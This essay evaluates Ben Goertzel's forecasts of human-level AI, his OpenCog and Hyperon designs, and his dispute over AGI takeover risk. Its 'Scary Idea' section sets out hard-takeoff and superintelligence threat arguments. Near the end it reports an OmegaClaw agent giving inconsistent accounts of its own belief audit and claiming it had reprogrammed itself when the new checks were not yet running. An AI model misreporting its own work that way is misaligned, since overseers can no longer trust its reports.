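# Ben Goertzel's forecasts of human-level AI, judged in hindsight

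## Ben Goertzel and his forecasts from 2005 to 2009

Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher and entrepreneur who has spent most of his career trying to build a machine with human-level general intelligence. Since 2005 he has repeatedly forecast that such a machine could exist in a decade or less, usually provided the work is funded. He has a doctorate in mathematics from Temple University and has held university posts in mathematics, computer science and psychology. *Ben Goertzel* (Nason, 2007) recounts that he founded Webmind, a "thinking-machine" company with more than 120 employees, and later ran the company Novamente, where he and a small team developed their own AI engine from 2001.

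Contract work kept Novamente going. Goertzel told Nason that the company took consulting jobs in fields from bioinformatics to finance until 2006, then turned to animated characters for virtual worlds in 2007. *Goertzel CV May 2021* lists more than twenty such contracts, including virtual dogs for the Electric Sheep Company and search tools for US Army intelligence. Goertzel (2010) recalled that in 2008 Novamente and the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the ethics and safety of advanced AI, first funded OpenCog, an open-source project that started from Novamente's code. He later founded SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services, and served as chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, the company behind the Sophia robot, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020).

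Goertzel did much to popularize the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). TechRadar's *Well, the end of aging and death wouldn't be bad* reports that he, Shane Legg and Peter Voss came up with it while looking for a book title. Goertzel learned only later that the physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the term in a 1997 article. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) edited the book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, which came out in November 2006. Goertzel also launched the AGI conferences, which gave researchers working toward AGI a regular meeting.

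In his interview with Nason, Goertzel defined narrow AI as programs that solve highly specialised types of problem. An AGI, by contrast, has enough autonomy and self-understanding to cope with unfamiliar kinds of problem, and so can solve many types. He thought the two were "qualitatively very different problems". He said Marvin Minsky and Danny Hillis believed that researchers could build a mind by solving many small problems and combining the solutions, but he doubted this. His definition doesn't specify a test or a level of ability. His usual target, human-level AGI, does set a level, but people still disagree about which human abilities count.

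Many of his forecasts appeared on his blog, *The Multiverse According to Ben*, which he described in November 2005 as a place for personal experience and opinion. Others come from talks and interviews, some of which survive only in someone else's summary. Their exact wording therefore deserves less weight than it would in a technical paper.

### How to score a forecast

Checking a forecast requires a date, a definition of the event, a probability and a statement of any condition. If one is missing, the forecast can be hard to judge even when the others are clear. "Human-level AI by 2020" gives a date but doesn't define the event, so judges might disagree about a program that passes university exams but cannot manage an office. A forecaster who says that AGI "could" arrive by 2020 gives no probability, so the statement may have been reasonable when he made it even if the year passes without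 AGI.

The main difficulty in judging Goertzel's forecasts is that they are conditional. A forecast such as "AGI in ten years if my project gets the money" should be scored only if the money arrives. If the project gets the full sum and ten years pass without AGI, the forecast has failed. If the project never gets it, the forecast is untested and Goertzel deserves neither blame nor credit. Classical logic counts an "if" statement as true when its first half is false, but under that rule anyone could make a correct forecast by attaching an impossible condition.

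Indirect evidence can still make an untested forecast more or less believable. A partly funded project should produce some results, and its results per dollar roughly indicate what the rest of the budget might have bought. But Goertzel held that general intelligence appears only when several learning and reasoning processes work together. In the Nason interview he described three algorithms, one each for probabilistic logic, evolving programs and allocating attention. Each on its own would need exponentially more computing power as problems grew harder, and his design was supposed to prevent this by letting each algorithm pass subproblems to the others. On that theory a half-built system might show very little, so weak partial results count against the forecast less than they otherwise would.

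Missed milestones are harder to explain away, at least when the forecaster chose them and had the means to reach them. Also, if organisations with vastly more money took much longer, a few million dollars a year was probably too little. But if those organisations used a different design, their record is better evidence of what AGI costs in general than of what Goertzel's design could have done.

### The forecasts in order

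Several of the early forecasts concern the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which smarter-than-human minds speed up technological progress so much that people can no longer take a meaningful part in it. Forecasting the Singularity is a larger claim than forecasting human-level AGI. The due dates below assume that Goertzel's condition held from the day he made each forecast.

| Made | Forecast | Condition | Falls due |
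|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | AGI after 3 to 8 years of work | A small, brilliant team with a good design | 2008 to 2013 |
| 2006 | Positive Singularity in ten years | "If we really, really try" | 2016 |
| Early 2007 | Powerful AGI "quite possibly" by 2020 | Concerted funding of the field | 2020 |
| Early 2007 | AGI in five years through Novamente | Enough funding, and everything goes right | About 2012 |
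| April 2007 | General AI in less than a decade | A "Manhattan Project"-style effort | By 2017 |
| October 2007 | Singularity by 2015 conceivable, by 2020 achievable | A concerted focus from 2007 | 2015 and 2020 |
| June 2009 | 80% chance of AI success within 10 years | About $3 million a year | June 2019 |
| June 2009 | 80% chance of AGI within 20 years | None | June 2029 |
| 2009 | Seven years left to a positive Singularity | As in 2006 | 2016 |

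Goertzel (2005) made the first of these forecasts on 2 December 2005, at the end of a frustrating day. In *More Venting about Scientific Narrowmindedness and Superintelligent Guinea Pigs*, he complained that medical researchers could not follow his methods for analysing genetic data, which he considered far simpler than his Novamente design. Investors had recently listened to his plans but made no serious offer. He wrote that AGI was "very possible" in three to eight years, but accepted that the money might never come and that he might end up like Charles Babbage, the Victorian inventor who never finished his computing engine. He also wrote that nobody else, including his own team, had grasped most of the design's subtlety. If so, nobody else could check his estimate. Nearly two decades later, Futurism's *Matter of Time* reported that he was still giving "three to eight years".

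In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk titled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, he recalled that talk and said seven years remained, according to The New Atlantis (2009). Both forecasts point to 2016, but the second fits less well with the condition in the title. If the ten years depended on an all-out effort, and that effort had not begun, he should still have said ten years in 2009. He evidently thought he lacked money and programmers, since he closed the 2009 talk by asking for funding and people who could write C++.

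In a talk that a Terasem journal printed in early 2007, Goertzel (2007) said it was much easier to predict what would happen than when, citing Microsoft's trouble in scheduling the next version of Windows. He expected the route through brain emulation to take until around 2040, because neuroscientists understood so little of higher cognition. He thought computer science could be faster but was riskier, since the designs might fail. He admitted that he had picked 2020 almost arbitrarily and joked that it had "a nice ring to it".

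The five-year figure for Novamente seems optimistic given the progress Goertzel described in that talk. The team had implemented perhaps 40% of the system after about five years of mostly spare-time work, and three people had only recently begun working on it full time. Its software controlled a humanoid figure in a simulated world, where the team was teaching it to play fetch and to remember that a hidden object still exists, which infants learn to do. Full funding would have sped up the programming, but Goertzel offered no evidence about how long the finished system would take to progress from playing fetch to adult competence.

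Goertzel argued for a national-scale effort in an essay that Futurismic's *The AI Manhattan Project* (2007) summarised on 18 April 2007. Futurismic gave the timeline as less than a decade and remarked that the head of an AI company "probably has a vested interest" in such a claim. The remark is fair and applies to nearly every forecast in the table, because Goertzel was usually asking for the money on which the forecast depended. This does not make him insincere, but it gave him a reason to favour dates near enough to attract an investor.

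Goertzel was sometimes more cautious in academic papers. In his 2007 paper in *Artificial Intelligence*, which Proulx (2007) summarised, he criticised the futurist Ray Kurzweil for overconfidence and asked for confidence intervals around Kurzweil's dates. He concluded only that AGI might be achievable "within our lifetimes". That October, he told Nason that a Singularity by 2015 was "not an absurdity" and that one by 2020 "should be patently achievable", given a concerted focus, but he attached no interval to either date. Asked why he would succeed where others had failed, he answered that his team had got the design right and that he knew of nobody else who had.

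Some of Goertzel's predictions are hard to score. In a 2008 blog post on artificial empathy, he gave no date for AGI but expected the rest of the general-AI problem to "soon follow" once researchers had solved empathy. He did not explain how anyone would know when they had. He also predicted that AI able to simulate people's feelings would become a research subfield within a decade.

### The 2009 interview as a worked example

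The clearest forecast of the period comes from an interview with Sander Olson on the website Next Big Future. A reader's comment on the blog Centauri Dreams reproduces the site's summary, dated 8 June 2009. Goertzel saw an 80% chance of "sentient AI" within ten years with proper funding, which he put at only $3 million a year. Without that money, he still saw an 80% chance of AGI within twenty years. The definition was loose, since "sentient" ordinarily means able to feel, and a machine could have general intelligence without feelings, or feelings without general intelligence.

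The ten-year forecast applies only if the project received about $3 million a year, or some $30 million in all. The twenty-year forecast has no funding condition and does not specify who builds the AGI, so a rival laboratory using a completely different method could fulfill it. Goertzel would then have been right about the date, but the result would not be evidence for his own design.

The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

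Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. If AGI arrives by June 2029, Goertzel scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it does not, he scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who said 50% would score 0.25 either way. If the true chance is *q*, Goertzel's expected score is 0.04*q* + 0.64(1 − *q*), or 0.64 − 0.6*q*, which is better than 0.25 only if *q* is above 0.65. The rule is designed to penalize confident misses heavily, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability he believes.

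A single result cannot show whether his confidence was justified, because a forecaster whose 80% estimates are sound will still be wrong one time in five. Goertzel has since named 2029 or 2030 as the most likely years for AGI, according to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*, so his later estimate falls close to the deadline.

### What his peers expected

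The best comparison for Goertzel's forecasts is a survey he helped to conduct. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes this survey of 21 participants at AGI-09, the AGI conference held in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and most of the others worked in companies or independent research organisations. Seventeen said they were actively doing AI research. The survey covered four milestones: passing a Turing test (conversing well enough to pass as human), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, producing Nobel-quality science, and exceeding human intelligence.

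Respondents gave a best guess for each milestone and dates for several levels of confidence. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) reports that the median dates for the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Drawing a straight line between the first two dates gives a chance of a little under 30% by 2029, against Goertzel's 80% for AGI. A forecaster who said 30% would score 0.49 if the event happened and 0.09 if it did not. The comparison is rough, because a program might pass for human in conversation without having general intelligence. Some respondents were closer to Goertzel. A Slashdot item by destinyland, *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, reports that seven of the 21 expected Nobel-level AI within twenty years, and that five of those expected superhuman intelligence along with it.

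AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, considers people at such a conference "highly selected" for optimism about timing. At AI@50, a 2006 meeting of academic AI researchers who mostly did not work on AGI, 41% of those polled thought computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% answered "never". Goertzel was therefore early even among people who shared his goal, and far from the academic mainstream.

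The AGI-09 respondents also disagreed with him about money. The survey asked how their dates would change with $100 billion a year for AGI research, although a typing error made this $1 billion on some forms. Their dates moved by only a few years. Many respondents thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable researchers, and some feared that so much money would slow the work down. Several preferred modest grants to many groups over a single crash programme. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the published version of the survey, reported this scepticism, along with majority support for designs that, like Goertzel's, integrate several techniques.

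His peers thus gave some support to his faith in small teams and integrated designs, but little to the idea that funding was the main thing missing. Goertzel's two forecasts to Olson imply that $3 million a year, spent on the right project, would bring AGI forward by about a decade. Goertzel (2010) returned to the question of funding that October in *What would it take to move rapidly*, asking whether fast progress would take an "AGI Manhattan Project" or something smaller.

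## The $25 million plan and the 2011 roadmap

In the post, dated 10 October 2010, Goertzel proposed a much smaller project, with a team of 33 people working for five years at a total cost of $25 million. He had just finished the last chapter of *Building Better Minds*, a 900-page book on CogPrime, the full design for a human-level mind that he wanted OpenCog to implement. He believed he knew how to build a thinking machine that would run on the computers of the day, and that he lacked only the money to do it.

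Ten of the 33 would be AI programmers, and five more would make OpenCog run efficiently across many machines. Five would work on robotics and five on a virtual world. A system administrator, two software testers, a project manager and someone in charge of documentation brought the number to 30. Goertzel, his long-time partner Cassio Pennachin and a business manager made up the rest. He assumed an average cost of $130,000 a person, including overheads:

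33 × $130,000 = $4.29 million a year

Hardware and an office took this to about $5 million a year. The total depended on where the team worked.

| Location and staffing | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Silicon Valley | $35 million |
| A cheaper American city | $25 million |
| A country such as Brazil or China | $13 million |
| The same, with more local staff | $10 million |

Goertzel expected this money to produce an AGI toddler, not human-level AGI. The toddler would be a virtual or robotic agent with roughly a small child's general intelligence, which researchers could then teach and study. The last chapter of the book described how such an agent would respond to the request "Build me something surprising out of blocks." His best guess was that the toddler would take five years, but he thought it might take as few as three or as many as eight. Even in the slow case, he expected "clearly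 observable dramatic progress" within three to five years.

In 2009 Goertzel told Olson that about $30 million over ten years would give an 80% chance of "sentient AI". At the American price, the plan's toddler alone would use up $25 million of that and half of the ten years, leaving about $5 million and five years to raise it to human level. Goertzel gave no budget or schedule for that last stage, and told one reader only that it might not take much longer. He told another that he would rather not fixate on whether the toddler took two, five or fifteen years. He was far more confident that a few years of well-funded work would produce something the world would notice, so visible progress is the fairest test of the plan.

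Goertzel estimated that his teams had implemented about 40% of CogPrime, depending on the measure. He had given about the same figure for Novamente in early 2007. Both estimates are rough, and he had kept refining the design in between, but together they suggest slow progress toward a complete system. He blamed this partly on contract work, since his teams had mostly built the parts that Novamente's customers needed. He also warned that 40% of a brain would not have 40% of a brain's abilities.

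He considered how he might be wrong. The timing of any software project is hard to estimate, and this one still contained several research problems, each big enough for a doctoral thesis. The universe might work in a way that makes AGI on a digital computer impossible. He might also be deluding himself, though he had examined his motives and didn't think so. He concluded that all the parts were "very likely to work roughly as expected", and that if they did, the whole system should reach human-level AGI.

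That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. If a design has ten independent parts and each has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Even if every part worked, the combination might not produce general intelligence, and nobody had yet built one that did.

Goertzel had spoken to people who respected the project and could afford to fund it, but they were not confident enough that it would succeed. He did not expect them to read 900 pages about it, so he hoped for an "AGI Sputnik" moment, a demonstration striking enough to do for AGI what the Soviet satellite did for space flight. The demonstration also needed money, so his best hope was to develop the virtual toddler enough for such a demonstration with the grants and contracts he already had.

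### The roadmap and its doubters

OpenCog had earlier published a roadmap for 2009 to 2011, with a monthly work schedule, and described that work as the early stages of a longer project. The 2011 roadmap covered the next decade. It forecast an AI scientist running its own laboratory by 2021 and listed "Full-On Human Level AGI" in the entry for 2019 to 2021.

Readers of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, argued over that date. The discussion began with *Ben Goertzel on Charity*, in which Kruel asked Goertzel which charity he would give $100,000 to. Goertzel chose OpenCog, but said that with $100 million he would have to look into other charities too.

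One commenter compared building an AGI with current software methods to building an aeroplane with Neolithic tools. He argued that OpenCog could succeed only if some AGI program was simple enough to build with those methods and the team had the right idea of how to write it. He thought each condition was improbable and the combination "vanishingly unlikely". Another reader objected that nobody understood AGI well enough to know what tools it required, so nobody should be very confident either way.

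A third commenter called the roadmap's date ambitious but not that extraordinary, and gave it about a 12% chance. The deadline passed at the end of 2021 without human-level AGI, so his estimate has a Brier score of about 0.01.

OpenCog's developers defended the plan in the same thread. One said the case for the design rested on intuitive arguments, mathematics and some experimental results, not a formal proof. He thought the work would probably take no more than about 20 years, "given adequate funding", but did not say how much that was. The project had few people working directly on it for a ten-year route to human-level AGI. Another developer admitted that, apart from a Hong Kong team with a two-year grant and some students in China, most contributors could work on OpenCog only through loosely related contracts.

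### Why partial progress might not show

A sceptical funder might have asked for intermediate results. In June 2011, Goertzel and Jared Wigmore, one of OpenCog's developers, argued in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* that even a project on the right track might have few to offer.

The 2011 roadmap started from the problem of measuring partial progress. Researchers can name reasonable tests for a finished human-level AGI, such as sending a robot through university on the same terms as a human student, but they cannot agree on a test that shows a system is halfway there. Proposed tests include answering questions about a story, learning an unfamiliar video game, and the "coffee test", in which a robot has to enter an average American house and work out how to make coffee. For each of these, some researchers think only a system close to AGI could pass, while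 others expect someone to pass it with a narrow program built for the purpose.

Goertzel and Wigmore explained the puzzle through "cognitive synergy", Goertzel's view that general intelligence needs several processes working together. In their example, a system with all ten necessary components has human-level intelligence, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything. The number ten was only an illustration, and they expected many routes to AGI, with different sets of components.

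Synergy alone does not make tests useless, since a system with six components might still outperform every rival at something. They therefore added a stronger assumption, "tricky cognitive synergy," which holds that for any given task, some much simpler system will do better than the six components. They reasoned that a component that has to cooperate with nine others may be harder to build than one that works alone, because it needs more internal flexibility. In their experience with OpenCog, preparing a process for close integration tended to take more work than preparing a similar one to work alone.

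If the assumption holds, a narrow program will beat a partly built AGI on any test. Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that developers "shouldn't worry all that much about producing compelling intermediary results". They acknowledged they had proved nothing, denied wanting to avoid testing, and said they would celebrate if someone found a good measure.

The hypothesis could be true, since many machines do nothing useful until the last essential part is in place. Tom Michael, a commenter who worked in neuropsychological assessment, added that damage to any of several brain areas can impair working memory because the areas have to work together. But people with such injuries can still do many things that no program could do in 2011, so brain injuries provide little evidence that six-tenths of a mind does almost nothing.

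The trouble for a funder is that bad designs also produce weak partial results. Suppose a funder gives the design a 10% chance of being sound. Suppose also that a sound project has a 90% chance of showing striking progress within five years, in keeping with Goertzel's confidence in 2010, and that an unsound one has a 20% chance. If five years pass without striking progress, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the design is sound:

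(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 1.4%

The funder should then probably stop. But if a sound project also has only a 20% chance of impressing anyone, the estimate stays at 10% whatever happens, and the funder has spent $25 million without learning whether to continue. These percentages are invented, but a funder can learn from impressive results only if sound projects produce them more often than unsound ones.

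The argument is also hard to reconcile with the progress Goertzel had promised eight months earlier. They could both be right if a full team would finish the missing parts in three to five years, with progress coming late and suddenly, but the funder would then have to spend $15 million to $25 million before seeing it. The "AGI Sputnik" plan is harder to reconcile with the argument, because Goertzel wanted that demonstration from an underfunded, partly built system, which was the kind he and Wigmore expected to disappoint.

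Goertzel still supported milestones elsewhere. With Adams, Arel and others, he was one of twelve co-authors of a roadmap that proposed seven scenarios as milestones on the way to human-level AGI. In *From here to AGI*, Goertzel and Yu later described the field's complex designs as "partially implemented and inadequately tested" and recommended developing early applications in several areas at once, including video games.

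Readers of the 2011 post suggested ways around the problem. Richard Loosemore wanted to judge a system by how it learned a skill as well as by the skill itself. Goertzel replied that someone could program in the finished skill and reveal it gradually. He answered a proposal for a large battery of different tasks by saying that the ranking would depend on how the tasks were weighted. He also doubted that a prize for text compression could measure intermediate progress.

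A funder could have avoided some of these difficulties by testing OpenCog's algorithms together and separately, without comparing them to a narrow AI system. If the algorithms helped one another as Goertzel claimed, two connected algorithms should solve harder problems than either could alone with the same computing power. One failure might only mean that too few parts were present, but repeated failures as the team added parts would be evidence against synergy.

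### The "Scary Idea"

Some readers of the budget post hoped that Goertzel would never get his money, because they thought an AGI might kill everyone. He answered them on 29 October 2010 in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The "Scary Idea" was his name for the belief that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity, but saw no good argument that this was likely. He could not find a careful statement of the argument for the idea, so he assembled one from what people around the institute had said and written.

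In his version, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon drift away from them. An AGI that reaches a certain level is also fairly likely to go through a "hard takeoff", improving itself so quickly that people have little hope of stopping it. Unless its designers have proved it safe beforehand, it will probably become a superintelligence that does not respect people's right to exist.

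Goertzel found the claim about random minds plausible but said it hardly mattered, because engineers do not choose minds at random. He considered human values robust, since they had kept changing throughout history and already took many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before a system had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual.

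He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. Physicists might revise the laws a proof relied on, and nobody knew how to turn "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. He also suspected that any intelligence running on realistic computing power would be partly unpredictable. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) again thought a guarantee unlikely, but argued that there were options between holding AGI back and rushing ahead recklessly.

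Goertzel recommended that researchers build artificial toddlers, robot butlers and other early AGIs, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" that would guard against dangerous technology. He worried much more about malicious people misusing early AGIs than about hard takeoffs. He also thought that delay would harm people, because advanced AGI would help cure diseases.

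His critics replied that he had misunderstood the point about values. They worried that programmers would underestimate how complicated good values are and fail to build them in. They were less worried that good values would decay. They argued that programs usually have bugs in whatever their makers have not tested, and that a self-improving AGI might not allow a second attempt. One reader said that engineers design a bridge for the worst load it could carry. Goertzel answered that people had learned to build bridges through much practical experiment, not just by sitting and thinking.

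He was right about bridges, but after a bridge falls, people are still alive to build a better one. The main disagreement is whether the first failures of AGI will be small enough to learn from. Goertzel's case for experiment therefore depends on his forecast of gradual progress. The two sides were closer on the wider dangers. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser (2012), writing as the institute's executive director, listed among their points of agreement that humans are on a risky course in general.

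Goertzel was still an optimist in 2026. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira asked him for his probability of doom. Goertzel said nobody could estimate it rationally and offered "π percent". He said he would speed up all AI research equally rather than slow it down, if he could, because he expected his own group to reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government at either speed.

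Goertzel compared making an AGI kind to raising a child, which he did not think was very hard. Shapira objected that some of a child's compassion is inborn. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion is inborn, and said that designers would have to give an AGI the right motivations and starting goals before anyone raised it. But designers would then still face the problem critics had raised, of getting values into the machine. He had a mathematical argument that a compassionate AGI with the right design would probably stay compassionate as it improved itself, but he had not convinced himself that a nasty one would become kind.

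Goertzel had moved toward his old opponents' view of how quickly AI would advance beyond human level. In 2010 he would not put odds on a hard takeoff, but by 2026 he expected a massive jump in ability within six to twelve months of human-level AGI. That would leave little time for the careful study on which his earlier optimism relied. He most feared the period between human-level AGI and superintelligence, because governments might use early AGIs in an arms race.

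Safety research became largely experimental, as Goertzel had expected. But in 2026 AI agents did harmful things that their developers had not intended. These agents were not superintelligent, so their behaviour does not prove the Scary Idea, but it shows that systems far short of a hard takeoff can cause harm without a malicious user. Goertzel could reply that the agents were language models inside what he described to Shapira as a "shallow agentic wrapper", and that he would build compassion into the core of the system. Nobody has yet built such a system with comparable ability, so there is no evidence that it would behave better.

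## What OpenCog built, and the argument about money

Goertzel's alternative to the language model is CogPrime, whose outline has changed little since Novamente. The design keeps everything the system knows in one shared store and lets several kinds of program work on it. OpenCog is the software that was meant to run CogPrime. Its developers now call the version from before the 2020 redesign "OpenCog Classic".

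### How the design works

The shared store is the Atomspace, a network of nodes and links. A node stands for something such as "sparrow" or "bird", and a link records a relation, such as "a sparrow is a bird". A link can also point to another link, so the network can hold statements about statements, such as "Anna believes that sparrows are birds". Each node or link can carry two numbers. Strength is the probability that the statement is true, and confidence is how reliable that probability estimate is. If three apples out of five are green, "apples are green" has a strength of 0.6. If 300 out of 500 are green, the strength is the same but the confidence is higher.

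Probabilistic logic networks (PLN) draw new conclusions from what the Atomspace holds. Potapov, Belikov and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks*, explain this with birds. If the store says that a sparrow is a bird and a bird is an animal, a rule finds the pattern "X is a Y, and Y is a Z" and adds the link "a sparrow is an animal". A formula then works out the new link's strength. For the rule that goes from "this is an apple" to "this is green", the formula is:

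P(green) = P(green | apple) × P(apple) + P(green | not apple) × P(not apple)

Suppose a robot is 90% sure that it is looking at an apple, and that 60% of apples and 20% of other fruit are green. Then:

P(green) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.56

These percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out confidence. According to *PLN and NARS* (2024), which compares PLN with a rival logic, both logics also cover induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (reasoning back to a likely explanation).

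Each step is easy, but a long argument requires the right steps in the right order. If 100 steps are possible at every point, there are 100⁵, or ten billion, five-step arguments. Attention allocation is meant to shrink that number. It gives each item in the Atomspace an importance value, and the other programs concentrate on the important items. It manages these values somewhat like money in an economy. If it cuts the possible steps at each point from 100 to ten, only 100,000 arguments remain.

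The third main component, evolutionary program learning, finds rules that nobody has written down. It generates many short programs, scores them on a task, varies the best ones and repeats. For example, it might find a combination of genes that separates long-lived flies from ordinary ones. PLN could then combine that rule with known facts about the genes, and attention allocation could steer the next search toward the most promising genes. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a brain that, when stuck on a problem in one kind of memory, translates it into another kind and tries a different way of learning.

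Potapov and his co-authors tried a small case of such cooperation. They connected PLN to PyTorch, a standard toolkit for training neural networks, and had PLN guess the colours of imaginary apples and bananas. PyTorch adjusted the strengths in the Atomspace to reduce the errors until the strengths settled at the correct fractions. They acknowledged that PLN could have done this task alone by counting. They also found that if the system learned its formulas and strengths together, its answers could be right even though the strengths no longer had a clear meaning. The experiment showed that the two methods could work together. Goertzel's theory also needs them to solve problems together that either would fail at alone, and the experiment gave no sign that they could.

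### From virtual dogs to robots

OpenCog's early showpiece was a virtual dog that learned tricks by imitation and reward in the online world Second Life. OpenCog blamed a downturn in the virtual-worlds market for the dog never going on sale, according to an announcement reproduced by LittleSis, a database of links between people and organisations. Toddlers also learn partly by imitation and reward, but they use them to pick up language, handle unfamiliar objects and work out what other people want.

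The next project came closest to the AGI toddler in the $25 million plan. From 2010 a team at Hong Kong Polytechnic University worked with Novamente on game characters controlled by OpenCog. The team aimed to build a working prototype of simple "artificial general intelligence" in a video game world, according to *OpenCog Hong Kong Project*. A second project, in 2013 and 2014, moved the software to small humanoid robots made by Hanson Robotics, and a third worked on conversation.

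In *OpenCog doing some basic reasoning via natural language*, Goertzel (2016) announced a video that August in which PLN, language comprehension, language generation and sentiment analysis worked together in the robot control software. He described it, fairly, as "simple but it's a milestone of system integration". The design depends on getting such parts to cooperate, and the demonstration was evidence that they could at least exchange information. But basic reasoning about a few sentences is a small part of what a toddler can do, and the demonstration came six years after Goertzel said a full team would make dramatic progress in three to five years.

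The Sophia robot made Goertzel's work far better known, but it is poor evidence about OpenCog. OpenCog supplied Hanson's robots with software for modelling emotion, among other things. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel recalls taking "great pains" to explain that Sophia ran some interesting AI subsystems but was less savvy and self-aware than she appeared, and says that many people did not listen. By 2023, language models were handling dialogue for Sophia and for Grace, a robot designed for elder care, though OpenCog Classic dealt with some of the meaning and memory in Grace.

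The most practical results came from biology. Goertzel credits Biomind, a company he ran from 2002 to 2011, with finding a genetic basis for chronic fatigue syndrome, and lists the US National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control among its customers. Biomind analyzed particular datasets, so its work was narrow AI by his own definition. Later his colleagues studied flies that live five to eight times longer than normal ones. In 2023 they were experimenting with PLN to work out which causes of the flies' longevity might also apply to people. This was a sensible use of PLN because they had too little data for the usual deep-learning methods. The research might one day help someone live longer, but it would contribute little to building a virtual child.

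According to his CV, Goertzel has published about 150 scientific papers across all his fields, and OpenCog's reported users include Huawei and Cisco. Neither fact is much evidence of progress toward general intelligence, since a company can use a graph database or a data-mining tool without caring whether it will ever lead to human-level AI.

OpenCog also failed to attract the large community of volunteers that its name implied. Goertzel admitted in 2023 that the project had "pretty much failed" at this, though it had drawn in a few brilliant developers. He said the software was hard to use, newcomers lacked simple demonstrations, and AGI had been unpopular until recently. OpenCog's official code page for PLN now carries the notice "The lead developer has walked away from the project."

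### Hyperon and the moving milestone

In 2015 Goertzel hoped to have a convincing "V2" demonstration by 2020. In a 2020 interview he moved the date to 2025. He also estimated that OpenCog Hyperon, the rewrite then being designed, would take one to two years with volunteers or modest funding.

Potapov, Vitaly Bogdanov and their colleagues had good reasons for deciding to rebuild OpenCog Classic almost from scratch. It was difficult to scale up and to use. When Potapov and Bogdanov connected it to a deep-learning library, it ran much more slowly than the neural networks, especially on graphics processors.

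Hyperon keeps the Atomspace but adds a programming language, MeTTa. A MeTTa program is stored in the Atomspace, next to the facts it works on. If the Atomspace contains "Sophia is a robot", a one-line program can search for anything of the form "$x is a robot" and return "I know Sophia the robot". Because programs and facts have the same form, one program can inspect and rewrite another, and a machine that is supposed to improve its own thinking needs some ability like this. Potapov argued that inspecting and rewriting the reasoning rules would be much harder if the developers wrote them in an ordinary language such as Python, because the system could not reason about that code.

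But a new language takes years to build. Goertzel had concluded in the 1990s that serious AGI researchers should probably not create one, because he had seen people realize after 30 years that they had spent most of their careers on programming languages. He thought Hyperon was different because his team already knew what it wanted to write.

The one-to-two-year estimate failed. In October 2023, Goertzel and colleagues were still planning an alpha, or early test version, for around the end of March 2024. In November 2025 the ASI Alliance, a partnership that includes SingularityNET, presented "Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1" at a technology conference in Lisbon. The estimate was conditional on at least modest funding, but the project surely had that by 2023, when a dedicated team linked to SingularityNET and the company TrueAGI was building the system.

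Alpha 1 was a set of tools for developers, so it was not the convincing demonstration due in 2025. The best candidate, OmegaClaw, arrived in 2026. Goertzel calls it the first product of the Hyperon research that an average person can sit down and chat with. It is an agent that runs continuously, pursues its own goals and keeps a long-term memory in the Atomspace. According to ASI Alliance's *OmegaClaw-Core*, the core is about 200 lines of MeTTa and relies on an outside language model, by default one of Anthropic's, for the rest.

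Goertzel's main example is a conversation with an OmegaClaw agent named Max Botnick. He gave it a 30-page mathematical paper about honesty, which he had written with the help of several language models. The agent objected that a system cannot correct a false belief it has no way of noticing, and proposed regular checks for contradictions between parts of its memory. It cited an earlier audit of its own beliefs as evidence. Goertzel accepted the objection and revised the paper.

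The exchange is impressive, but it is weak evidence for Hyperon. The agent first reported that five of its seven beliefs about itself were inflated and that a colleague's challenge had exposed them. Later it reported that the colleague had caught two of the seven. Goertzel quotes both figures without reconciling them. According to the post's subtitle, the agent "reprogrammed itself accordingly", but when Goertzel asked some days later, the agent said the new checks were built but not yet running in its main loop.

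The conversation also doesn't show which part of the system deserves the credit. Goertzel describes OmegaClaw as "vanilla LLMs" with a thin but real layer of Hyperon memory and reasoning on top. He senses "more of a there there" than in ordinary chatbots and agents, but does not compare it with the same language model using an ordinary memory. He says it is not human-level AGI. It can discuss mathematics that no toddler could follow, but that ability comes largely from the language model, not from a CogPrime mind that learned the mathematics.

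Goertzel has since proposed a much better test. After the AGI-26 conference in 2026, Goertzel, in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, suggested adding one mechanism at a time to a group of OmegaClaw agents and measuring the effect on a wide range of tasks. The team would run the system with no additions, with each mechanism alone, and with the mechanisms in combination. For two mechanisms, X and Y, the extra benefit of combining them is:

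Synergy = score with both − score with X − score with Y + score with neither

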